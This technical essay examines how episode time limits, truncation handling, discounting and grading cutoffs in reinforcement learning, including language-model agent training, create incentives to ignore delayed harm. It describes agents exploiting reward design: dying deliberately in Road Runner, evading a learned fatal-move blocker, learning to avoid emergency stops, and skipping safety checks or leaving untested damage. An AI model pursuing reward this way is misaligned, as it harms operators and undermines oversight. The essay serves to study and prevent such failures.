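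Designers can create the effect by accident when they add a constant to every reward, which looks harmless. Adding a constant c changes the undiscounted return by c times the number of steps in the episode. This preserves the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length, but can reverse it if the agent can affect the length. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, includes a pair of three-state environments that isolate this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the time limit or step into a third that ends the episode. It should keep moving between the two states when every reward is +1, and step into the third at once when every reward is −1. An algorithm that wrongly learns negative rewards for all states will do very well on the second task and fail the first.

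Suppose a failure in the plant at step 70 brings the agent a penalty of 5 units at each of the 30 remaining steps, and the plant earns nothing during that time. The agent can order a shutdown, which brings a single penalty of 20 units and ends the episode. It will do so, because it would lose 150 units by continuing. If the shutdown stops the losses, the owner would want it too. But if coolant keeps leaking in the closed plant, the owner's losses continue after the agent's penalties have stopped.

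An agent that can end the episode can also avoid delayed consequences of its earlier choices. It could take the shortcut at step 40 and end the episode after step 89, before the failure at step 90. It would give up 11 steps of output for a gain of 1 unit, which benefits it only if each step of output is worth less than about 0.09 units. Valuable output therefore discourages ending early, but less so near the time limit, when little output remains.

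Some designers use the same effect to discourage failure. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to reproduce recorded movements and ended the episode when a character's torso or head touched the ground. The character earned no reward for the remaining time, so falling reduced its total reward. Ending episodes early also kept early training from consisting mostly of characters struggling on the ground. The deterrent weakens as the time limit approaches because there is less reward left to lose.

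An agent may also get itself killed to collect later reward, rather than to escape a penalty. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) discusses agents that play the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. The agents learn to die on purpose at a precise moment on Level 1 so that they repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. If death had ended the episode with a value of zero, the agents could not have gained those extra points by dying.

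Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths by training a second program to block fatal moves, using 4.5 hours of human interventions as examples. An early version stopped the agent's usual way of getting killed, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote, probably because that position looked unlike the blocker's training examples. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the examples and retrained the blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

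### Storage that runs empty at the end of the plan

Control engineers know the effect of a fixed end from systems that don't learn. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the system to compute the best plan over a limited window, carries out the first part, and then computes a new plan. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), on long-term energy planning, uses the term "end effects" for the increasingly short-sighted choices that such models produce as the end of the window approaches.

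Energy storage shows the effects of a fixed end time clearly, because stored energy is worth nothing to a planner that ignores everything after that time. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, models a European energy system through one year in monthly stages. The model sets the cost after the last month to zero, so without a further condition the planner "would empty the storage greedily", which is consistent with its objective. Schmidt therefore adds a penalty for ending the year with a different storage level than at the start. *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage* (2026) found that, for batteries that buy and sell electricity, making a target charge at the end more likely can reduce the profit earned before then.

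Ignoring what is left at the end of a planning period can be expensive. Girard (2026), in *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms*, simulated a Norwegian reservoir through a dry year, with a controller that planned one week at a time. When the controller placed no value on the water left at the end of each week, the year cost 57.7% more than with perfect foresight. When it used a water value averaged over other weather years, the year cost 3.07% more. Using the value from a single wet year was worse than using none, at 69.7% more, because water is worth almost nothing in a wet year and the controller drained too much of it.

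The end of the window can also keep a controller from storing energy. In *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, Msaad and McAllister (2026) simulated a small, efficient battery and a much larger, less efficient one over 24 days of changing prices. A controller with a one-day window almost never charged the large battery, and its total cost was 54.6% above the optimum. A crude rule with no planning charged the large battery when electricity was cheap and used it when electricity was expensive. Its total cost was 39.6% above the optimum. Adding a condition, based on that rule, on where each plan should end reduced the one-day controller's excess cost to 5.4%.

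A longer window can help too. Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC*, found that a campus energy system with no condition on the final state needed a window of several days to approach the cost of a good repeating schedule. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, give an exact test for storage. The operator makes two plans, one that ends with the store as empty as possible and one that ends with it as full as possible. If both plans can reach the same storage level at the end of the part the operator will carry out, the window is long enough, regardless of later prices. They also show that for some problems no finite window is long enough.

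Even when the window is long enough to get today's decision right, the plan usually still ends greedily. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) compares many optimal plans to a long drive in which the best route joins the highway, stays on it for most of the trip and leaves it near the destination. Mathematicians call this the turnpike property. The highway corresponds to the best steady state, but leaving that state can lower the running cost for a while. In one version of a fish-harvest problem in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020), the running cost eventually drops below its steady-state level after the plan leaves the best steady state. The time spent away from that state stays bounded however long the plan is, much as the plant's agent skips the last 50 flushes in an episode of any length.

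A controller that keeps replanning may never carry out the end of its plan. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) simulated a controller that decides each day how far to restrict social contact during an epidemic. Plans for 30, 60, 90 and 120 days all began with a strict lockdown and reopened too early near the end, because the total cost left out infections after the last day. When the controller made a new plan every day and used only its first day, the premature reopening always lay later in the plan, and the total cost over 149 days varied by less than 0.15% between planning windows of 7 and 70 days.

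Replanning worked there because the hospitals were already close to capacity, so even a one-week plan covered enough of the lockdown's benefit to justify it. It did not help the controller with two batteries, which replanned every half hour and still undervalued charging the large one. An agent trained in fixed-length episodes cannot postpone the ending. It reaches the last steps whenever an episode runs to the time limit, and training reinforces whatever earned the most reward in those steps.

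## Can a value estimate carry costs back from beyond a time limit?

Many time limits exist only to make training easier. Researchers stop a simulated robot after 1,000 steps so that it starts again and meets more varied situations, but they want it to learn to walk indefinitely. The learner can therefore use its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that the limit cut off, rather than counting them as zero. If that estimate reflects damage that would happen after the episode, the damage can still count against an action taken during it.

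After a termination, such as a fall or a delivered parcel, no more reward can follow. A truncation interrupts a task that could have gone on. The targets for the one-step update differ accordingly:

```
termination:   target = r
truncation:    target = r + γ V(s′)
```

At a truncation, the learner uses the same target as at any ordinary step. A limit that is part of the task, like the final whistle in football, counts as a termination, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note from the Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of environments.

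Take the plant with γ = 0.99, episodes of 100 steps, the shortcut at step 60 and the failure at step 110. Suppose that sensors show the corrosion building up, and that the learner has seen equally corroded lines earlier in other episodes, for example when the agent skipped a flush at step 20 and the failure came at step 70. It has then learned what such a state is worth. Leaving aside ordinary output, which is the same with or without the shortcut, the estimates come to:

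| | Limit treated as a termination | Limit treated as a truncation |
|---|---|---|
| State just after the last step, 9 steps before the failure | 0 | −457 |
| State at step 100 | 0 | −452 |
| State at step 61 | 0 | −306 |
| Taking the shortcut at step 60 | +1 | −301.5 |

The failure now lowers the shortcut's estimated value by about 302 units, as it would in a plant that ran forever. Bootstrapping removes the effect of the time limit but not the discounting, so a failure more than 618 steps after the shortcut would still not deter the agent.

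### Short episodes for long tasks

Pardo and colleagues call this method partial-episode bootstrapping. They tried it on the small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points, again with episodes of at most three steps. An agent that starts six moves from the larger goal cannot get there before the limit. But some episodes start right next to the goal, and they raise the value of that cell to 49. Episodes that start one cell farther back then bootstrap from the 49, and so on outward. With their formula for the agent that treats the limit as a termination, the values along a path to the larger goal settle at:

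| Moves from the larger goal | Limit treated as a termination | Limit treated as a truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31 | 48 |
| 3 | 20 | 46 |
| 4 | 12 | 45 |
| 6 | 4 | 42 |

A cell next to the smaller goal is worth 19 to an agent that then steps into the goal. Without bootstrapping at the limit, a cell four moves from the larger goal is worth less than that, and the agent goes to whichever goal is closer. With bootstrapping, the larger goal is worth more despite the extra moves, and the agent learned to go there every time, even though no single episode contained the whole trip.

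The Hopper is the one-legged robot that threw itself forward just before the time limit when it could observe the time remaining. Trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. With training episodes of 300 steps, the method significantly outperformed standard PPO on the Hopper and on a two-legged walker.

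The leap disappears because a fall takes far less than 200 steps to develop. The robot falls many times in the middle of its episodes, so the learner comes to assign a low value to leaning too far forward, and that value is the same at the time limit as at step 50.

Pardo and colleagues also built a task with no natural end. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target, earns a reward of 1, and then has to push the cube to a new target. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets. This makes sense, since an agent that treats step 50 as the end places little value on where the ball and cube are after the first target is reached.

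Bootstrapping at the limit also helped with experience replay, where the learner stores past steps and trains on them again. Earlier work had found that a large store can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid task with a 200-step limit, but the size of the store hardly mattered once they bootstrapped at the limit. They argue that where an agent runs out of time depends on how it behaves, so if the learner treats those moments as real endings, old steps in the store record endings that no longer fit the current policy.

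### When the estimate misses the damage

In all these tasks, the learner had plenty of experience of what follows states like the one at the time limit. The estimate can leave out the plant's failure in three ways.

Suppose that no sensor shows corrosion, so the plant looks the same after step 100 whether or not the agent flushed the lines. The learner then has only one value for both cases. If a tenth of these plants are about to fail, that value may be about 46 units lower than for a sound plant, but the learner subtracts those 46 units whether or not the agent flushed the lines, so skipping the flush still comes out 1 unit ahead. An agent that keeps a record of recent observations and actions, or uses a network with internal memory, can use its past actions to tell the two cases apart.

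The later stages of the damage may also be missing from the data. Suppose that the chance to skip a flush comes up only at step 60 and that every episode starts with clean lines. The corrosion is visible at step 100, but no episode has continued long enough to show its effects. The state after the last step appears in the updates only as s′, the state to bootstrap from, so the learner never corrects its value. In a table, that state keeps its initial value, usually zero. A neural network will extrapolate from milder corrosion, which never reduced the reward in the training data.

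Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend starting episodes from varied states. In the plant, the designer could start some episodes with lines already corroded to different degrees. The failure would then happen within the 100 steps of those episodes, and its cost would spread back through the value estimates to the shortcut.

An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives some idea of how much missing data can matter. The researchers improved a simulated lunar lander's policy using a supervisor that could only press an emergency stop. The learner treated each stop as a truncation, so it bootstrapped. The lander succeeded 99% of the time when the supervisor made no false stops, and 92% of the time when false stops were so frequent that they would have interrupted 80%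 of successful landings. Success fell to 61% when they would have interrupted 99% of successful landings. Pronovost and colleagues attribute this decline to the later states that the learner no longer got to observe.

Finally, the damage may fall on something that carries no reward. If the leaking coolant poisons a river and no reward reflects it, the correct value of the leak for the learner is zero. Adding sensors, memory or longer runs will only bring its estimate closer to zero. The lunar lander also had this problem. When the supervisor pressed stop only because of the craft's horizontal position, the remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which the stops did not cover.

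So bootstrapping can carry a cost back across a time limit only if the cost appeared in the learner's rewards at some point in training and the learner can recognize, at the limit, a state that leads to it.

A wrong value estimate at the time limit can be worse than none. Girard's reservoir controller, for example, lost more money with a water value from an unusually wet year than with no water value.

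### How software marks the end of an episode

For years the most popular software for these experiments made it easy to get the last update wrong. In OpenAI's Gym library, an environment reported the end of an episode with a single signal, `done`, for falls and time limits alike. Learning code then typically used it to switch off the value of the next state. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, from the documentation of Gym's successor Gymnasium, contrasts that line with the correct one:

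```
wrong:   target = r + γ · (1 − done) · V(s′)
right:   target = r + γ · (1 − terminated) · V(s′)
```

Gym recorded the reason for the ending in a side field, but most users didn't know about it. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and found that only one handled both kinds of ending correctly. Gym 0.26 replaced `done` with two separate signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers rejected designs that would have kept old programs running, because those programs would have continued to ignore truncations without any error message.

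*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, it doesn't matter if the car is about to crash as it crosses the line. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it loses some time but drives more safely toward the end. Neither setting is wrong in itself. The designer has to decide which one describes the task, and the answer isn't always obvious. The Farama Foundation lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. That is sensible if the boundary is just the edge of the laboratory, but if the robot would fall down a staircase there, the learner should not value the next state as though the robot could carry on.

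Even with separate signals, a learner can bootstrap from the wrong observation. Many programs reset the environment automatically when an episode ends, so the next observation they return belongs to the new episode. If the learner bootstrapped from it in the plant example, it would give the corroded plant the value of a clean one and leave out the 457 units. *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026), a library that covers more than 300 environments, therefore stores the final observation of the old episode separately. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), which speeds up these calculations on graphics processors, also distinguishes the end of a batch from the end of an episode. Algorithms such as PPO collect experience in batches of, for example, 128 steps, and a batch may stop in the middle of an episode. The learner has to add the estimated value of the next state there too, or the end of the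 batch acts as an unintended time limit.

With experience replay, the learner should also recompute the final state's value each time it reuses a stored step. Otherwise, a value computed before the learner knew about corrosion would continue to leave out the failure. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, recommends storing the final state so that the learner can recompute its value.

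Correct handling of time limits helps most when agents often reach them. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that it brought significant improvements, especially for two simulated robots that regularly last the full episode. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) looked at several existing programs and found that their developers often avoided the issue by assuming that environments never time out, or do so only on the last step of a batch.

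The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real termination, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most common bug in computing returns. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit per step while upright, so staying up forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. If the code bootstraps from the fallen state, it uses a value estimate that no episode ever corrects. A neural network may put that estimate near 100 too, because the robot looked much the same a moment earlier, and the computed return then barely drops when the robot falls.

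Treating a truncation as a termination can also create an unintended incentive. Pronovost and colleagues marked the lander's emergency stops as terminations and set the reward for being stopped to zero, which should have left the policy unchanged. The policy learned to avoid the stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. Stopping early cut off all the reward the learner still expected, and this loss outweighed everything else. To fix this, the researchers give a stop with penalty e the target −e + γV(s′) instead of −e alone.

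### Returns that use more of the actual rewards

Learning from the actual return of a whole episode, known as a Monte Carlo return, works even if the agent can't observe the corrosion. If the agent skips a flush at step 40 and the failure comes at step 90, the return includes the loss. But it includes nothing after step 100. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how, in language-model training, a length cap can even cut off an answer before it can be scored.

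Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, deal with the missing rewards by running episodes for longer when they prepare a value function. If no reward is larger than r_max in size and the designer tolerates an error of τ, the new limit is

```
T_ext = T + ln( τ(1−γ) / r_max ) / ln γ,   rounded up
```

For the plant, with r_max = 500, τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the runs would need 1,177 steps instead of 100. The formula allows for a loss of 500 at every later step, so a single failure would need fewer steps. Longer runs can reveal invisible damage and stages of corrosion that no 100-step episode reaches, but not damage that doesn't affect the reward.

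An n-step return is a compromise. It adds up n actual rewards and then bootstraps:

```
r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})
```

With n = 10, a penalty travels back ten steps per update instead of one. This also leaves fewer opportunities for errors to build up. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that one-step Q-learning accumulated large errors over long tasks whatever the settings, and that n-step returns helped. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a chain of H steps:

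```
(H/n) · L  +  (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²
```

L is the average squared error of an update, and Ā measures how the recorded actions compare in value with those the learner would now choose. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second grows with n, because a longer return includes more rewards from actions that the current policy might not take. With one-step updates and a typical error of 5 units, the error over 40 steps would be about 32 units, which is small compared with the 302 units for the plant's failure. But a failure 400 steps away should lower the estimate by only 9 units, and errors of this size could easily hide that drop.

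Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoid choosing a single n. They estimate the advantage of an action, which is how much better it turns out than the learner expected from that state, by averaging over all values of n with weights that shrink by a factor λ. The average simplifies to

```
δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
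A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …
```

Each δ is the difference between the learner's estimate of the return before a step and its estimate afterwards. At λ = 0, only the first δ counts, as in a one-step update. At λ = 1, the sum is the actual discounted return minus V(s_t).

γ and λ both shrink later terms, but they do different things. Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted total as the real goal, and γ as a way to reduce noise. On that view, γ below 1 biases the estimate even if the value function is perfect, whereas λ below 1 does so only if the value function is inaccurate. The plant shows the difference. Suppose the failure comes 50 steps after the shortcut and still within the episode, so that the true loss is 499 units. At γ = 0.99 the estimated advantage of the shortcut is:

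| λ | Value function reflects the corrosion | Value function misses the corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −301.5 | +1 |
| 0.97 | −301.5 | −65 |
| 1 | −301.5 | −301.5 |

If the value function reflects the corrosion, the whole loss shows up as a surprise when the learner takes the shortcut, and λ makes no difference. If it doesn't, the surprise comes only with the failure, and the learner multiplies it by γλ for every step in between. At λ = 0.97, a failure more than 153 steps away would then not deter the shortcut, compared with 618 steps at λ = 1. If the failure comes after the time limit, a value function that doesn't reflect the corrosion gives +1 in every row.

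A λ of 1 is not always better, because actual returns are noisy. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that learning was fast early on with λ = 0.97, but higher values did better in the long run. Near the end of an episode, the usual calculation also puts most of the weight on the longest available return (94% with three steps left and λ = 0.97). *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proposes rescaling the weights, which would give each of the three returns about a third. The learner would then rely more on its short-range value estimates close to a time limit.

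### The discount term that most algorithms leave out

Nota reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, in a popular software library and found that all omit the weight γ^(t−1) that the exact gradient of the discounted return gives to step t. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms mentions the omission.

A two-step task shows why the resulting update need not be the gradient of any single objective. In the first state, the agent can continue or stop. Continuing leads to a second state, where one action earns a reward of 1. Let p be the probability that the agent continues and q the probability that it then takes the rewarded action. The update for the first choice weights the reward by γ, because the reward is one step away, and the update for the second weights it by 1. An objective of γpq would fit the first update and pq would fit the second, but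 no function fits both unless γ = 1. Nota proves this by showing that the cross-derivatives, which must be equal for any gradient, differ by a factor of γ.

The worst case that Nota constructed works similarly. The agent makes two choices, with γ = 0 and one parameter that controls both. The good action earns 1 unit at the first choice. At the second, it loses 2 units but leads to a reward of 100. The bad action has the opposite effects. With the correct weights, only the first choice would count at γ = 0, and the agent would learn the good action. Without them, both choices count equally. The bad action looks worse by 2 units at the first choice but better by 4 at the second, so the agent learns the bad action and ends up with a total of −99 instead of 99.

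The conflict arises because one parameter controls both choices. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual update reaches the best discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for every state and the updates are exact. The missing weight then changes only how fast each choice improves. Neural networks share parameters across states, so this guarantee does not cover them, but the paper also shows that the mismatch shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* gives a similar bound on the difference from the undiscounted gradient. Nota's result is also limited, because it concerns the plain update summed over whole episodes and does not carry over directly to everything that PPO or soft actor-critic does.

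Restoring the weight is not an obvious improvement. At γ = 0.99, the last action in a 1,000-step episode would have a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent would learn almost nothing from it. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) suggest in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that training on later steps may help the network learn useful features even when the discounted return is the real goal. Wang and colleagues report that standard PPO can outperform a version with the weight restored.

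For the shortcut at step 60, the missing weight affects how strongly the learner reinforces or discourages the action, but not whether the action's advantage is positive or negative. The sign still depends on γ, on λ if the value function is inaccurate, and on whether any value estimate at step 100 reflects the later failure.

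## Where does the cutoff fall when language-model agents are trained?

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually set the discount factor γ to 1, use the actual final score, and don't estimate any reward beyond it. The grading time, when a person or program computes the reward, then limits which consequences count.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each new token is an action, and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a maximum length. An agent works in turns. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model writes the next command. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the episode,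 for example 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. Every run ends, so the return is finite without discounting. Discounting per token would also make rewards at the end of a long run count for almost nothing at its start. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, agent runs last 10 to more than 100 turns and often total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Even at γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of a 100,000-token run would have a weight below 10⁻⁴³ at the first token.

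### One score for the whole run

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and the learner compares the reward R_i of each attempt with the rest of the group:

```
A_i = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R)
```

Every token of attempt i gets the same advantage A_i, so training makes an attempt as a whole more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below it.

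Suppose a language model runs the plant with one command per step, and a program adds up all output and losses at the end of step 100. Four of eight otherwise identical attempts take the shortcut at step 60. If the failure comes at step 100, the careful attempts score 499 units more, so they get an advantage of +1 and the shortcut attempts get −1. If the failure comes at step 101, the shortcut attempts score 1 unit more, so they get +1 and the careful ones get −1. Training then encourages the shortcut as strongly as it would have discouraged it one step earlier, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the 1-unit gap the same weight as the 499-unit gap.

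Real attempts also differ in ways unrelated to the shortcut, which weakens the incentive to take it far more than the incentive to be careful. If these differences in output have a standard deviation of 20 units, the careful attempts come out ahead by about 2 when the failure counts, while the attempts with the shortcut come out ahead by about 0.05 when it doesn't. With a pass-or-fail reward, the shortcut's extra unit matters only if it turns a fail into a pass. Still, a small advantage can add up over many updates if nothing counteracts it.

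Even when the failure counts in full, the learner may be slow to link it to the shortcut, because all 100 steps of a failed attempt get the same penalty. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Over many groups, the rewards and penalties for sensible steps tend to cancel because those steps also occur in successful attempts, while the shortcut keeps appearing in failed ones. But if all eight attempts take the shortcut and fail alike, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the group.

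Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, narrow down the blame by grading more often. They trained agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer applications that come with automatic checks. A request to move one alarm and switch off two others, for instance, has three checks. The researchers run the checks after every turn and reward the turn for the change in the share that pass. With γ = 1, the return from turn t is

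```
G_t = R + c (Φ_T − Φ_{t−1})
```

R is 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise, Φ_t is the share of checks that pass after turn t, and c is 0.5. A turn that breaks something covered by a check immediately gets a negative reward. With the smallest of three models, this reward raised the share of tasks completed from 66.3% under GRPO to 71.5%. More frequent grading helps the learner find the turn that did the damage, but the return still stops at Φ_T, measured after the last turn, so any later damage doesn't affect it.

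### A step instead of a fade

Under discounting, a cost loses weight gradually as it moves further away. A single undiscounted reward gives a cost its full weight up to the grading time and no weight afterwards. For the shortcut at step 60, the table shows how many of the failure's 500 units count:

| Failure at step | γ = 0.99, plant runs forever | One reward, grading at step 100 | One reward, grading at step 200 |
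|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 452 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 334 | 500 | 500 |
| 110 | 303 | 0 | 500 |
| 160 | 183 | 0 | 500 |
| 700 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The last column changes only the grading time. The agent still takes 100 steps, but the plant then runs for another 100 with routine maintenance before the program adds up the losses. GRPO needs no change, because it uses R_i in the same way however late R_i is computed.

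Grading the agent some time after it stops can also capture the delayed consequences of its last actions, which a longer episode can't do. If every skipped flush causes a failure 50 steps later, the best policy skips the last 50 flushes however long the episode is. If the agent instead stops at step 100 and is graded at step 150, even a flush skipped at step 100 causes its failure before the grading, so the best policy skips none.

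All of this assumes that the grader detects the failure, but real graders check only a limited list of things. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal on a temporary cloud machine. Each task comes with a verifier, a program that tests the result, and the reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20. The median task has four tests. If the agent deletes a file that none of them covers, the reward stays the same, even though the deletion happened well before the grading.

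The verifier has at most 15 minutes before the system reclaims the machine. If the agent leaves behind a setting that would fill the disk within a week, the full disk can't lower the reward, because the machine will no longer exist by then. A test could still detect the setting itself if someone thought of that test beforehand, just as a grader that measured corrosion at step 100 could penalize the plant's agent for a failure due at step 110.

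T1's training includes a value function, but it covers the same period. Both γ and λ are 1, so the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. The value function learns only to predict the verifier's score, and its prediction replaces the group average as the baseline. The researchers had also tried GRPO on these tasks, and the model solved 46 of the 89 test tasks after 10 training steps and again after 20.

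A value function of this kind therefore can't replace the bootstrapping that let Pardo and colleagues' robots learn from falls after a time limit. That method requires estimating the rewards that come after the cutoff, and here there are none. Yang, Jiang and colleagues list bootstrapping among the techniques that language-model researchers have largely not explored.

### What a smaller γ does to these agents

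With one reward at the end, γ no longer determines how a late cost compares with an early gain. The return from step t is

```
G_t = γ^(T−t) R
```

In the plant, if the failure comes before the grading, R includes both the shortcut's 1 unit and the failure's 500. Discounting at γ = 0.99 shrinks both by the same factor, so the shortcut remains a bad choice. If the failure comes after the grading, R doesn't include it, whatever the value of γ.

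When γ is below 1, early turns get less credit for a success that takes ten more turns than for a quick one. If failures score −1 instead of 0, early turns also get less blame for a slow failure than for a quick one, which is probably not what the designer wants.

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, show a case where the preference for short runs helps. GEM is a collection of training environments for language-model agents. In one of them, the agent has to guess a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters at several discount factors, applied per turn. Smaller values led to fewer guesses and moved the agent toward about 5.6, which they give as the optimum. (That figure is the base-2 logarithm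 of 50. Perfect binary search would average 4.9 guesses and never need more than six.)

GRPO, as people usually apply it to agents, treats the whole interaction as a single action with a single reward. This in effect fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. Researchers who want efficient agents under GRPO have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns.

Ma and colleagues trained agents in AppWorld with γ = 1 and with γ = 0.95 per turn, at three model sizes and with three training runs for each. Discounting reduced the share of tasks completed from 71.5% to 68.5% for the model with 4 billion parameters, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the one with 9 billion, and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the one with 35 billion.

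They explain the drop with what they call a length tax. Insert one turn that changes nothing, and every later reward arrives one turn later, so the earlier turns lose a fraction 1−γ of the credit they would have received from those rewards. At γ = 0.95 that is 5% per added turn, whatever the turn is for. When every attempt in a group succeeded, the shortest one had the highest average credit in more than 90% of groups. With γ = 1 and the same attempts, that share was between 5% and 16%. The agents duly learned to use fewer turns, including turns that they needed. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the results by difficulty were:

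| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues write that success on easy tasks hardly changed. That is accurate for the smallest model, whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.6%, but less accurate for this one.

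Because discounting penalizes longer runs, it can also discourage precautions. Suppose a run always succeeds if the agent spends one extra turn on a safety check, and fails 3% of the time if it doesn't. Without discounting, training favours the check. At γ = 0.95, the extra turn reduces the earlier turns' credit for success by 5%, while skipping the check reduces their expected credit by only 3%. Training therefore favours skipping the check, even though the failure the check prevents would occur before grading.

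Some evidence, however, favors mild discounting. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Their method, GTPO, discounts per turn. Averaged over two benchmarks, the model scored 46.86% at γ = 0.9, 46.18% at γ = 1, and lower at 0.7 and 0.5. The researchers conclude that choosing the right γ is crucial.

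I would put little weight on a gap of 0.7 points, and the comparison may not be a clean one.

The agents had at most three turns, so discounting could shrink a reward by no more than 19%. GTPO also gives wrong answers partial credit if their code resembles code from right ones. On both benchmarks, the scores listed for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run without partial credit. In a comparison of two runs without partial credit, discounting lowered the average score from 46.18% to 45.29%.

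The results are compatible given what the extra turns were for. An extra turn in the guessing game is a wasted guess, but the harder AppWorld tasks need long runs, and a discount penalizes necessary turns as much as wasted ones.

### Runs that hit a limit

*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, at first followed the usual practice of scoring answers cut off by the length limit as failures. This can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. The researchers then tried masking, which leaves the cut-off answers out of the update. Masking raised the score on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

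They later added a length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens, rises steadily over the next 4,096, and reaches 1 at the hard limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally scores 1, so one with 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. After one other change, adding this penalty raised the result from 38% to 41%.

In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about masking. They trained models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and raised the length limit in stages. They tried masking in the early stages, when the limit cut off many answers, and then dropped it. Penalizing the cut-off answers did not hold back later progress, and it taught the models to use fewer tokens. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that learns to be brief under a tight limit can still use a longer limit later, whereas DAPO's limit was never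 raised.

Neither penalizing nor masking a cut-off answer estimates how it would have ended. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, an answer that had a 70% chance of turning out right when the limit cut it off gets −1 under a penalty and no score under masking. Bootstrapping would give it the expected score, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Whether that is the better target depends on whether the limit also applies when the model is in use. If it does, an unfinished answer is worth nothing to the user, even if it would probably have been right.

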